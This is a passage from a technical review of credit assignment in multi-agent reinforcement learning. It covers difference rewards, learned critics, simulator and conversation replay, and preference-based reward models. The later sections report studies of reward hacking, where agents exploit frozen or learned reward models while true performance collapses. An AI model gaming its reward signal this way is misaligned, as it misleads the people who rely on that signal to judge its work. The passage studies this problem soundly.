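| Reward network | One hidden layer, 256 units | Two layers, 128 hidden units |
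| Dr.ReinforceR in multi-rover: policy rate, network rate | 0.0005, 0.025 | 0.0025, 0.0025 |
| Dr.ReinforceR in predator–prey: policy rate, network rate | 0.0005, 0.0001 | 0.0005, 0.0025 |
| COMA in multi-rover: policy rate, critic rate | 0.00005, 0.0005 | 0.01, 0.0005 |
| COMA in predator–prey: policy rate, critic rate | 0.0001, 0.005 | 0.01, 0.0005 |

The number of runs is uncertain because the journal version's main text gives 30, while its appendix still gives 10 for every experiment. Unlike the preprint, the journal version reports that the experiments use PyMARL, a software framework that includes the official implementation of COMA, and that all the agents in a team share the parameters of one policy network.

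More runs make the curves more reliable but don't make a network more accurate. The change from means to medians could matter more because, if the reward network failed badly in a few runs, those runs would lower the mean return but might leave the median almost unchanged. Both versions still report the mean prediction error, so this applies only to the returns.

The new network settings are the most likely cause of the lower errors. In multi-rover, the reward network's learning rate is a tenth of the old rate of 0.025, which came from a search with three agents. Rewards cover a wider range in larger teams, so the same rate produces larger changes to the network's parameters, which may have kept the network from converging. But a network that had not converged should also predict rewards badly on the agents' own play, and the preprint reports the multi-rover problem only for the off-policy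 set. So the second layer may also have helped, by changing how the network generalises.

The journal version's learning rates count against the idea that the reward network has to learn much faster than the policies, but only weakly, because much else changed from the preprint. In the preprint's multi-rover experiments, the network's rate was 50 times the policy's, and larger teams fell behind. In the journal version, the two rates are equal and larger teams don't fall behind.

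In the journal version, COMA's policies have a learning rate 20 times that of its critic in both grid tasks, although the usual rule is that critics should learn faster. These values came from a search with three agents, but they may partly explain COMA's very poor results in predator–prey. That possibility makes the comparison weaker evidence that returns are harder to learn than rewards.

The journal version's main comparison also has a flaw. In predator–prey, Dr.Reinforce uses a policy learning rate of 0.0025 and Dr.ReinforceR uses 0.0005, so the two methods differ in more than their source of rewards. In the preprint, both use 0.0005 in both tasks.

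The journal version does not show that the bias from the agents' behaviour has gone away. Castellini and colleagues repeat the warning almost word for word, but correct a slip in the preprint by changing "fostering" to "hindering" in the description of how skewed samples affect the network's ability to generalise. The low errors are compatible with the warning, since a network can generalise well in two simple tasks and still fail in others.

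### The noise test

Both versions include a separate test of how much wrong predictions distort difference rewards. Castellini and colleagues sampled state-action pairs from each task with three agents and computed the true reward for each of one agent's five actions. They then added random noise to these rewards, averaged them under a policy that picks each action equally often, and compared the resulting difference rewards with the true ones. They repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of noise.

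Noise from a normal or uniform distribution did little harm. Castellini and colleagues attribute this to symmetry, since positive and negative errors tend to cancel. Averaging over actions also helps. With five equally likely actions and independent noise, the standard deviation of the noise in the average is 45% of that in a single prediction. Masking, which randomly replaces some rewards with 0, did more harm, especially in multi-rover. In predator–prey, many rewards are already 0, so masking does not change them.

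"Difference Rewards Policy Gradients" concludes that difference rewards tolerate common types of noise and that this helps explain why Dr.ReinforceR outperforms COMA. But errors from skewed data differ from the noise in this test, which is independent for each action and new in every repetition. A network makes the same error about the same state-action pair until its parameters change, and its errors on related actions also tend to have the same sign. If all five predictions are too high by 2, their average is too high by 2, and neither averaging over actions nor repetition reduces the error.

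Masking is a closer match, because a network might predict something near 0 for actions it has hardly seen. However, masking affects common and rare actions alike. And if a policy picks every action equally often, the agent has no rare actions, so its own choices can't skew the data. Suppose each of five actions has a reward of −50, and the network wrongly predicts 0 for four of them. Under the noise test's policy, which picks all five equally often, the average prediction is off by 40. If the agent instead takes the fifth action 90% of the time, the average is off by only 5, because the four wrong predictions make up only 10% of the average.

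More importantly, the test compares difference rewards but doesn't train any agents on the noisy values. A large error in a difference reward doesn't necessarily change what an agent learns. If masking hides 20% of the rewards and all five are −50, the average prediction becomes −40 and the agent's credit is −10 on average instead of 0. But the credit falls by 10 whichever action the agent takes, so this doesn't affect the average update for the current step.

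Masking, the kind of noise that looks most harmful in the test, may even be useful on later steps because it would make the agents less short-sighted. If it hides 20% of the predicted rewards, the later residuals are on average 20% of the true rewards, so the update keeps a fifth of the later rewards that exact predictions would remove.

### StarCraft

In the journal version, Castellini and colleagues also tested Dr.ReinforceR on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat maps in which each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. The opponent is the game's own AI at the "Very Hard" setting. They ran every method 10 times on every map, using learning rates chosen on one map, 2s3z. They couldn't include Dr.Reinforce because the game doesn't provide the rewards for actions the agents didn't take.

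Dr.ReinforceR's returns are almost never below those of the other methods. It clearly beats COMA on several maps where the team has different types of units, and it does well on 25m, which has 25 agents. High returns don't always lead to victories, though. On some of the hardest maps, such as MMM2, Dr.ReinforceR may win few battles even though its returns are far above those of the other methods.

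The exception is the map so_many_baneling, where COMA does well but Dr.ReinforceR doesn't. Castellini and colleagues suggest that the difference return leads each agent to take the action with the highest immediate reward, such as hitting an enemy within reach. If that strategy loses the battle, the agents never receive the large reward for winning and have no reason to change. COMA's critic predicts the whole return, so its agents can learn to choose actions that are rewarded only later.

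This explanation agrees with the derivation in the previous section, and it would also account for teams that collect high returns without winning. It has little to do with skewed data, because a perfect reward network would make the agents more short-sighted. But it remains a hypothesis, since there is no comparison with exact rewards and the journal version doesn't report the network's errors on these maps.

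The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Li, Xie and Lu, whose agents did badly on StarCraft maps when the full predictions were subtracted. But Li, Xie and Lu varied the amount of subtraction within one method, whereas Castellini and colleagues compared Dr.ReinforceR with other methods. Dr.ReinforceR may therefore look good on these maps partly because its competitors are weak.

### Separating skewed data from other causes

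None of these experiments varied only the network's training data. The preprint's evidence is that off-policy error and lost performance both grow with team size in one task. But a larger team also has more joint actions, a more crowded grid and a harder coordination problem, any of which could lower returns even without skewed data.

A direct test would be fairly cheap in the grid tasks, because the reward formula is known and a program can compute the reward for any pair. The agents would train as usual, but the reward network would learn from one of three sources:

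- The pairs that the team actually plays, as in Dr.ReinforceR.
- The same states, with one agent's action replaced by a random one.
- States and joint actions drawn uniformly from all possible pairs.

All three conditions would use the same number of examples, network, learning rates and random seeds. The second source resembles the pairs that the algorithm queries, and the third also covers states that the agents avoid. Besides the returns, the experimenters would record the policy-weighted error on the queried pairs and the average later residual after each action. They would need to record these throughout training to catch errors that mislead the agents early and then disappear.

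Each condition would also need runs with two kinds of policy update. The first set would use the full difference return, with which better data could lower the returns by making the agents more short-sighted. The second set would therefore subtract only the current step's prediction, so that any difference between the data sources would come from noise in the updates.

If the agents' behaviour causes the errors, a network trained on their own play should have larger errors on the queried pairs than one trained on the second source, and the gap should widen in larger teams. If the network is too small for the task, both should have large errors. With eight agents, a network trained on uniform data might have the largest errors, since nearly all the joint actions in that data are ones the algorithm would never query.

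## Checking learned credit by replaying the simulator

That test requires a known reward formula. Many environments have no known formula but have a simulator, and a simulator that can return to an earlier moment can produce the missing rewards. Moghaddasi used simulator replay both to train agents on exact difference rewards and to measure the error in the credit assigned by trained critics.

### How a replay works

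A replay starts from a saved copy of everything that affects what happens next. In FLARE, the wildfire simulator that Moghaddasi built, this means the fire, the agents' positions, their water and timers, and the state of the random number generator. The program then takes four steps:

1. It restores the saved moment.
2. It changes one agent's action and keeps the teammates' actions for that step.
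3. It runs the simulator forward with the same random numbers as before.
4. It compares the two outcomes.

A replay can cover one step or the rest of the episode. In the longer version, the teammates' actions stay fixed only on the first step. After that, every agent follows its policy and reacts to what it observes in the replay.

Reusing the random numbers, a technique called common random numbers, keeps chance from affecting the comparison. Suppose a crew always saves exactly one cell from burning. Without the crew, 10 cells burn if the fire spreads slowly and 50 if it spreads fast, and the two are equally likely.

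| Run with the crew | Run without the crew | Cells apparently saved |
|---|---|---|
| Slow fire, 9 burn | Slow fire, 10 burn | 1 |
| Fast fire, 49 burn | Fast fire, 50 burn | 1 |
| Slow fire, 9 burn | Fast fire, 50 burn | 41 |
| Fast fire, 49 burn | Slow fire, 10 burn | −39 |

With common random numbers, only the first two rows can occur, and the answer is always 1. With independent ones, all four rows are equally likely. The average is still 1, but a single comparison can be off by 40. For any two outcomes $X$ and $Y$,

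$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

Common random numbers make the covariance large, because a fire that spreads fast in one run also spreads fast in the other.

On 32 saved moments in FLARE, independent random numbers made the variance of one-step difference rewards 934 times larger. Averaging out the extra variance would take 934 times as many replays. About 47% of the values were also negative, although suppression can never increase burning in this simulator. Moghaddasi made these measurements under an earlier version of the rules, which let aircraft treat single cells without using water.

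### Training on replayed difference rewards

In FLARE, a fire spreads, partly at random, across a 64 × 64 grid for up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft act at the same time. Each chooses one of 20 actions, which combine five movements (including staying put) with four suppression choices (including none). Ground crews can wet single cells or clear firelines, which are strips without fuel, but a fireline has to start from the edge of the map or another fireline. Aircraft need water and can't drop it next to ground crews. The burn score averages each cell's capped burning time over the map, so lower is better.

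The difference reward removes an agent's suppression and replays one step. Let $x_t$ be the fire, $P_t$ the suppressions that take effect on step $t$, $P_t^{-i}$ the same set without agent $i$'s, and $\xi_t$ the random numbers for the fire's spread. Then

$$D^i_t = r(x_t, P_t, \xi_t) - r(x_t, P_t^{-i}, \xi_t),$$

where $r$ is minus the burning added on that step, averaged over the map. An agent that treats the same cell in the same way as a teammate gets 0, because the cell would have been just as wet without it. The method costs up to one extra simulated step per agent.

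Moghaddasi trained agents with MAPPO on four signals, with eight runs per signal. Each run used a different random seed and lasted about 3 million agent steps. Moghaddasi then tested the resulting policies on the same 30 new fires. Each score below is the average of the middle four of the eight runs.

| Signal | What each agent receives | Burn score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team's reward | 26.6% | 26.1–26.9% |
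| Local reward | A count of the cells it treats on or next to burning cells | 24.7% | 24.0–25.8% |
| Difference reward | The burning that its suppression prevents on that step | 20.9% | 19.1–22.8% |
| Learned credit | The credit that a COMA-style critic gives its action | 27.0% | 26.6–27.4% |

Difference rewards beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of same-seed runs. The local reward also gives each agent its own feedback, but it rewards work that duplicates a teammate's or saves nothing, which may explain why it helped less. Difference rewards still did best when ground crews had to carry their water and firelines could also start from burned ground, with a burn score of 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward.

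A one-step replay gives an agent no credit for a fireline that stops the fire ten steps later. On the one fire that Moghaddasi examined closely, crews trained this way mostly wetted burning cells directly. The shared reward includes the later benefits of a fireline, yet it produced worse agents, so noise was probably the bigger obstacle in this task. In tests under the earlier rules, a scripted strategy with a full view of the fire beat agents trained on difference rewards when the fire had three starting points and when the team had more aircraft.

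### Why learned credit did not help

The critic used to compute the learned credit received the state of the fire, the teammates' actions, and every agent's position, water and timers. Even so, agents trained with the learned credit did worse than those trained with the shared reward in seven of the eight pairs.

Half of these policies stopped changing, which was part of the problem. The software limits each action's raw score to between −10 and 10. Once all 20 scores lie outside that range, the gradient is zero and the agent stops learning. Two runs ended with the same fixed action and identical results on all 30 fires. But this can't be the whole explanation, because learned credit still did worse than the shared reward in all eight pairs when the limit was removed, scoring 27.3% against 26.6% (lower is better).

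The missing outcomes of untaken actions are another candidate. Moghaddasi tested this by replaying some of those actions for one step and training the critic on the results. For an untaken action $b$ and the action $a$ that the agent took, the critic's new target was

$$y_b = G_t + (r_b + \gamma v_b) - (r_a + \gamma v_a).$$

Here $r_b$ and $r_a$ are the two actions' rewards on that step, $v_b$ and $v_a$ are the critic's values for the states they lead to, and $G_t$ is the critic's usual target for $a$. The burn score improved from 27.3% to 26.9%, but it was still worse than with the shared reward in all eight pairs.

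This counts against missing data as the whole cause, but it isn't decisive. Each training update included 512 of these targets, while the agents left about 78,000 actions untaken in the same data. The targets also depended on the critic's own predictions for everything after the first step. With the extra targets, three of the eight policies failed a check for agents that barely respond to their observations or still act almost at random, compared with one of eight without them.

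### Good predictions of returns, bad credit

Moghaddasi then audited the critics from the four runs whose policies could still change. For each critic, he took eight moments from the agents' own play. From each moment, he tried all 20 of each agent's actions and ran the simulator to the end of the episode 16 times per action, for about 20,000 replays per critic. He then calculated credit with COMA's formula, using average returns from the replays instead of predicted returns.

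The critics predicted returns well, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for) between 0.91 and 0.95. They were much worse at assigning credit. The last three columns of the following table give typical (root mean square) values in thousandths of the return's units.

| Training seed | R-squared for returns | Error in predicted returns | Error in the critic's credit | Size of the measured credit |
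|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 1.26 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 15.9 | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 11.6 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 13.4 | 2.09 | 0.17 |

The errors in credit were 9 to 16 times as large as the measured credit, so giving every action a credit of zero would have been far more accurate. With 64 replays per action, at moments earlier in the episode, the ratio was 20 to 42. More replays raise the ratio because they reduce noise, which inflates the measured credit, so even the highest figures may be too low.

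The table also shows how a critic can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One agent's choice changes the return by about 0.1 thousandths, while the error in the predicted return is about 100 times that. For the critic in the first row, the returns vary by about 55 thousandths from moment to moment. A critic can predict most of that variation from the size of the fire alone, while learning almost nothing about what a particular crew contributes.

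Skewed data don't explain these errors well. The audit weights each action by how often the policy chooses it, so rare actions have little effect on the result. Each critic also ranked the actions almost identically for every type of agent, even before training. The median rank correlation between agents was 0.98 to 0.99 (1 means identical order). In a small trial with three seeds, combining separate outputs for each type of agent with the replayed targets lowered the correlation to 0.14 to 0.30, but the burn score was still 26.9%.

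The audit could not establish whether the critics put each agent's actions in the wrong order. This gap is important because whether agents learn to choose better actions depends on relative credit. The size of the credit matters less, because MAPPO rescales credit within each batch. If a critic made every credit exactly ten times too large, the agents would learn the same thing. The replays were too noisy to check the critics' relative credit. With 16 replays, the measured credit was about as large as its random error. For one critic, Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action and still did not reach the precision set in advance.

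These are also critics, which predict the return, whereas a reward network predicts only one step's reward and so doesn't have to separate an action's effect from everything that happens later. Chance would still be a problem, because it affects a single step of the fire far more than one crew does. FLARE could test a reward network with less computation than a critic, because each check would replay one step instead of the rest of an episode.

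### Restoring a conversation

Teams of language models can often be reset to an earlier point without a special simulator. If the agents read only text that the system has recorded, restoring that text restores everything that affects their next messages. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this to measure the credit for a single message. Its method, C3, samples several alternative messages from the same agent at the same point. It inserts each in turn, lets the rest of the team finish and records the final reward.

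Suppose there are $n$ alternatives and the team finishes from each one $c$ times. Let $\hat{Q}_j$ be the average final reward after alternative $j$. Its credit is the difference from the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne j} \hat{Q}_k.$$

The estimate is unbiased if the text really does contain everything that matters. What remains is sampling noise, with variance

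$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{(n-1)\,c} \right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the final reward after a given message. The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula, and the noise that Chen and colleagues observed in teams with 2 to 10 decisions per run was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted amount.

This setting allowed the comparison that was too noisy in FLARE. A "Reasoner" wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and an "Actor" wrote the solution. For each of 100 problems, Chen and colleagues ran the Actor 16 times on each of four alternative plans and ranked the plans by the results. C3, with four runs per plan, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference ranking. A second set of 16 runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with it, so C3 was close to the best possible agreement. A critic that learned from 400 other problems had a correlation of 0.29,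 and training it on up to four times as many runs did not bring it up to C3's level.

The same unchanged policy generated the plans in both the training data and the test, so the coverage ratio was 1 and a shift in behaviour can't explain the critic's poor ranking. As in FLARE, a learned function assigned credit poorly on the agents' own behaviour.

C3 also improved training. After training with a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per message, the two-agent team solved 82.8% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run received the same score and 69.3% with MAPPO's critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the differences nearly vanished. C3 reached 89.5% and MAPPO 88.9%, while the untrained team already solved 88.5%. Much of the gain under the 512-token limit may therefore come from learning to answer briefly. The 2,048-token results also come from only one trained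 model per method, whereas the 512-token results come from five.

C3 used fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer test, 120 million against 192 million. Both methods completed eight runs per problem, but MAPPO generated eight plans and eight solutions, for 16 messages, while C3 generated two plans and four solutions to each, for 10 messages.

Replay is less reliable in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the runs for the first agent's alternatives into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its wording hardly affects the answer. The team would have to run the chain to the end about 65 times from each alternative, instead of four, to make the noise as small as the real differences.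 Replay can therefore be unbiased and still be useless for judging a single message that matters very little.

### Removing an agent, or imagining the rest

Li and colleagues use a simpler comparison that needs no alternative messages. They have the Solver answer both with and without the Thinker's message. This comparison works only for the Thinker, because a team without a Solver gives no answer. The Solver's reward instead combines the team's result with the Solver's result when working alone.

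Chen and colleagues object that removing a message puts the next agent in an unusual situation, so the comparison measures the value of having the agent there rather than the value of what it wrote. In their test on 150 problems, where a correct answer scores 1, this moved the estimated credit up or down by 0.1 to 0.2 on average, though part of that is sampling noise. The shift is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank. For the same reason, Li and colleagues can treat the Solver's result when working alone as a valid baseline for the Thinker. The shift matters when a method compares credit across agents or problems.

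The evidence for removal is weaker than for C3. Li and colleagues report only one run per setting. In a second comparison, which used a different optimiser, one team scored 84.4% on MATH500 with removal and 87.0% with the shared reward. In the three teams they checked after training, removing the Thinker lowered scores by only 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so there was little individual contribution to measure.

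COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, avoids replay. It samples imagined continuations from the agents' policies and scores them with its fitted reward model. The agents have to generate more text, but the method needs no further reward evaluations. This can avoid a lot of computation when each evaluation involves running software tests or asking another model to judge. In their programming experiment, four agents produced 12 runs per training round. Replaying every run four times for each agent would have added 192 reward evaluations to the original 12.

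Deshmukh and colleagues also tested C3, and it did badly. In a simple task with ten agents, where every method was allowed the same number of reward evaluations, C3's regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward, averaged over training) was 0.273, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward and 0.102 for COSAC. Part of the disagreement between the two papers probably comes from how they run C3. Chen and colleagues use the same eight final answers to credit both agents, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues add separate replays for each agent, which leaves fewer updates for the same number of evaluations.

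COSAC's reward model brings back the risk of prediction error, and one experiment measured how much such error can increase regret. Two agents each chose one of four numbers and earned 1 if both were odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. No sum of separate contributions can represent this reward. When COSAC's model was such a sum, its regret was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 from using the shared reward with no individual credit. When the model included terms for pairs of actions, regret was 0.084.

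COSAC's results with language models are promising but uneven. On ten science questions where four agents had to agree on the right answer, COSAC's average reward during training was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the shared reward and 0.56 for C3. On ten programming tasks, COSAC averaged 0.95 and the shared reward 0.87. A single task accounted for 81% of the programming gain, and the two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 runs.

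### When replay is inexact or impossible

Recorded text is not enough to replay a run if the agents also change something outside it, such as files on a computer. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) switched code-repair agents to a different language model partway through a task. The program first rebuilt the files by rerunning all earlier commands in a fresh copy of the environment, and the rebuild was exact in 707 of 708 cases. When the switch came early, only 3% to 8% of the recorded later steps still applied, so old logs can't replace a new run.

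A difference between two runs also doesn't prove that the change caused it. Gonuguntla repeated runs without changing the models, at a setting that is supposed to make their output repeatable. One model took a different course in more than 90% of these repeats and another in about half. A replay study therefore needs such repeats to measure how much of the variation is noise.

Even restoring the text exactly may not restore the model's state. When a model rereads a passage it wrote, its software may add numbers in a different order than before, and the tiny rounding differences can change a close choice between words. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) estimated the credit of single tokens at such close choices, both by resuming from the model's stored internal state and by making it reread the text. Rereading changed whether the estimate was positive, negative or zero in 34%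 to 49% of cases, while resuming from the stored state a second time did so in 9% to 23%.

These errors averaged about zero, so they should do little harm to a method like C3 that averages over many runs. They matter more for methods that pick out individual "critical" tokens. Software that always adds the numbers in the same order removed the differences completely.

Some systems can't be replayed. A physical robot can't return to the moment before it dropped something, and a remote service may change between two requests. Chen and colleagues accept replay for systems that record and restore everything relevant, and for systems where any missing part is random and the program can redraw it from the right distribution. They advise against relying on replay unless someone has shown that the system meets one of these conditions.

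## When the learned function is the reward itself

Every method described so far needs an environment or a checker to score what the team did, but many tasks have no such score. In preference learning, a model of people's judgements replaces the true reward, so nothing in the policy update offsets the model's mistakes. Most research on this concerns a single agent, usually a language model, and the work on teams is recent.

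### From comparisons to rewards

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. After a start from human demonstrations, training repeats a cycle:

1. The agent plays and learns from the reward model's predictions.
2. A program picks random pairs of clips from that play, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long.
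3. An annotator marks which clip is better, or marks the two as equal.
4. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.

Let $R_\psi(\sigma)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip $\sigma$. The model turns two such sums into the probability that the annotator prefers the first clip:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R_\psi(\sigma^2) - R_\psi(\sigma^1)\right)}.$$

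This is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a clip whose sum is 2 higher should win 88% of the time and two clips with equal sums should each win half the time. Training adjusts $\psi$ to make the annotator's actual choices more probable.

A comparison therefore gives information only about the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding the same number to every step's reward does not change the predicted preference, and neither does moving reward from one step of a clip to another. Comparing a clip with an identical one gives no information, because the formula gives 50% whatever rewards the model predicts.

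Labels are also scarce. Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 comparisons for 50 million steps of play, so the annotator saw the equivalent of about 0.7% of it. In most runs the annotator was a program that knew the game's score. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues point out that an agent exploring at random may reach too narrow a range of states for the annotator to convey much. But both games are hard to explore even with the true score, so the reward model isn't the only obstacle.

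In Dr.ReinforceR, the observed reward still decides which current action does better. Here the prediction decides. Suppose an agent picks action A with probability $p$ and action B otherwise. With a policy gradient method, the average update to its log-odds of A is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\left[\big(R(A) - R(B)\big) - \big(e(A) - e(B)\big)\right],$$

where $e$ is the residual. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, but the model predicts 5 for A and 6 for B, the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1 and the agent learns to choose B.

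### Errors that spread and errors that vanish

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when new labels come from the policy's own output, features the reward model overrates become more common in the data and features it underrates disappear. They call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the data caused by the learning system itself. As with COMA's critic, new data can then correct overpredictions, but underpredictions remain.

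With comparisons, the correction also requires pairs in which only one example has the feature in question, because only these pairs give the model information about it. If a share $p$ of the policy's outputs have the feature and the program pairs outputs at random, such pairs make up $2p(1-p)$ of the data.

| Share of outputs with the feature | Informative pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
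| 10% or 90% | 180 |
| 2% or 98% | 39 |

An overrated habit that has almost completely taken over is thus about as hard to correct as an underrated one that has almost vanished. But a habit that spreads from 2% first passes through the middle of the range, where annotators see many informative pairs, while one that shrinks from 2% never does. This agrees with the warning by Casper and colleagues that errors can accumulate once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

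Without new labels, even overrated behaviour goes uncorrected. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces a well-known early example from the Atari experiments. The experimenters took the fully trained reward model from the best run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent's reward according to the frozen model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. During the original training, annotators could label new tricks as the agent found them, but they never saw the new agent's tricks.

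Leike and colleagues recommend labelling throughout training for this reason. They also point out that a reward model has to be right about states the agent has never visited, so that the agent seeks out the good ones and avoids the bad ones. Labelling the agent's own behaviour can't prevent a mistake that must never happen, because the agent has to make the mistake before anyone can label it.

How often to collect labels is a matter of judgement. According to Casper and colleagues, collecting them too often wastes the information in existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move to regions where the reward model is unreliable. This shift is hard to detect without some labelled examples from those regions.

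### Reweighting old labels

Because new labels cost money, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tried to get more out of existing ones in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the usual procedure for language models, a starting policy $\pi^1$ generates pairs of responses, people label them, and developers fit a reward model once. They then train the policy on that model with a policy gradient algorithm, often PPO. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two policies distribute probability, discourages drift away from $\pi^1$.

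Suppose there are unlimited labels. Write $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\psi)$ for the reward model's average loss on pairs that policy $\pi$ writes, $\psi^\circ$ for the parameters that minimise it under $\pi^1$, and $\psi^*$ for those that minimise it under the current policy $\pi^i$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\psi^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\psi^*).$$

The two sides are generally equal only at the first update, when $\pi^i$ is still $\pi^1$. After that, the standard procedure keeps using $\psi^\circ$ where it should use $\psi^*$. Such an estimate is inconsistent, meaning that more data of the same kind don't bring it to the right value. The policy gradient depends on the reward model, so it is generally inconsistent too.

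The argument assumes that the model is too simple to match human judgements exactly. If the model could match them, and every response had some chance of appearing, the same parameters would be best for both policies. The additive model of robots 1 and 2 was a small example of the same problem, because its best fit changed with robot 2's behaviour.

The remedy is to give each old pair an importance weight, which says how much more likely the current policy is to write that pair than the starting policy was. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the weight is

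$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The probability of the annotator's choice cancels out because the same person would judge the same pair in the same way. Minimising the weighted loss on old pairs is therefore equivalent, on average, to minimising the unweighted loss on new ones. This weighting needs no new labels, only the probabilities that both policies assign to the old responses.

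The weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes every token in two 50-token summaries 5% more likely, that pair gets a weight of $1.05^{100} \approx 132$. Ackermann and colleagues' guarantee gets looser in proportion to the largest possible weight. In one of its terms, offsetting a tenfold increase in that maximum takes a hundred times as many labels. In a team, each agent whose policy has changed would multiply the weight by a further factor, though the experiments involve only single policies.

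Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\eta$. They refit the model after every 100,000 training samples instead of after every update, and then measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of from $\pi^1$. The table shows how often a large reward model, used in place of human judges, preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. The corrected runs had three training stages.

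| Task | Policy | Standard training | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows is a single run. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

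These gains are large, but the weights probably did not produce most of them. In all the main language experiments $\eta$ was 0.001, which turns a weight of 132 into 1.005. Much more extreme weights would still have some effect, but most pairs probably counted almost equally. Raising $\eta$ to 0.03 produced no clear trend. In a separate single-run test, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. No run in that test refitted the reward model with equal weights, so the test can't show how much the weights add.

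The clearest demonstration of the weights themselves is a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units, where the researchers did not flatten the weights. The corrected policy came close to the best possible one in three stages, while standard training stalled.

### New labels in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new labels in each of four rounds. The latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs of answers in place of people. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels, then trained the 410-million-parameter policy on it. They ran most settings eight times.

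Refitting helped considerably. After one round, a policy's score from the labelling model fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its start. After four rounds, with a fresh start each time, policies at similar distances still scored above zero. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after four.

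Keeping all the old labels worked better than using only the newest ones, especially at moderate distances from the start. The amount of data seems to have mattered more than its variety. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds but kept the data set at its original size, the sample did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Some benefit from variety would be expected from the table of informative pairs, since old data still contain alternatives that the policy has since dropped.

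The variety of the policy's output did matter. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable approach, though it gives up any further gains that continued training might bring. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, despite the new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policies' output having become less varied. Moving the policy only part of the way from its earlier starting point improved the average score but didn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

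So new labels can repair the reward model without repairing the policy. All the models in this experiment were very small by current standards, and a program supplied the labels, so gains may level off at a different point in other settings. Using a larger reward model, with 160 million parameters, improved the results.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a different approach, which keeps the reward model and adds penalties to it during training. A language model reads the policy's recent output, looks for new ways of exploiting the reward model and describes each one. A judge checks later output for the described behaviour. This could catch habits that the reward model overrates without new human labels. It helps less with good behaviour that the reward model underrates, because the policy seldom produces it.

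### Data that can't certify an equilibrium

With several agents, it matters which joint actions the comparisons include. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies how to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of comparisons. Data covering only the equilibrium are not enough for this, although earlier work had shown that data covering the best policy are enough for a single agent.

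Take the two-agent game in which AA pays 10 and BB pays 6. If the data come from a team that always plays BB, every comparison sets BB against BB and the labels are coin tosses. Now suppose that the data include three of the four joint actions, and that there are enough comparisons to settle their rewards:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | never seen |
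| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 6 |

If the missing reward is 0, BB is an equilibrium. If it is 8, BB is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can gain 2 by unilaterally switching to A. Both games produce the same labels, so collecting more of the same comparisons can't distinguish them.

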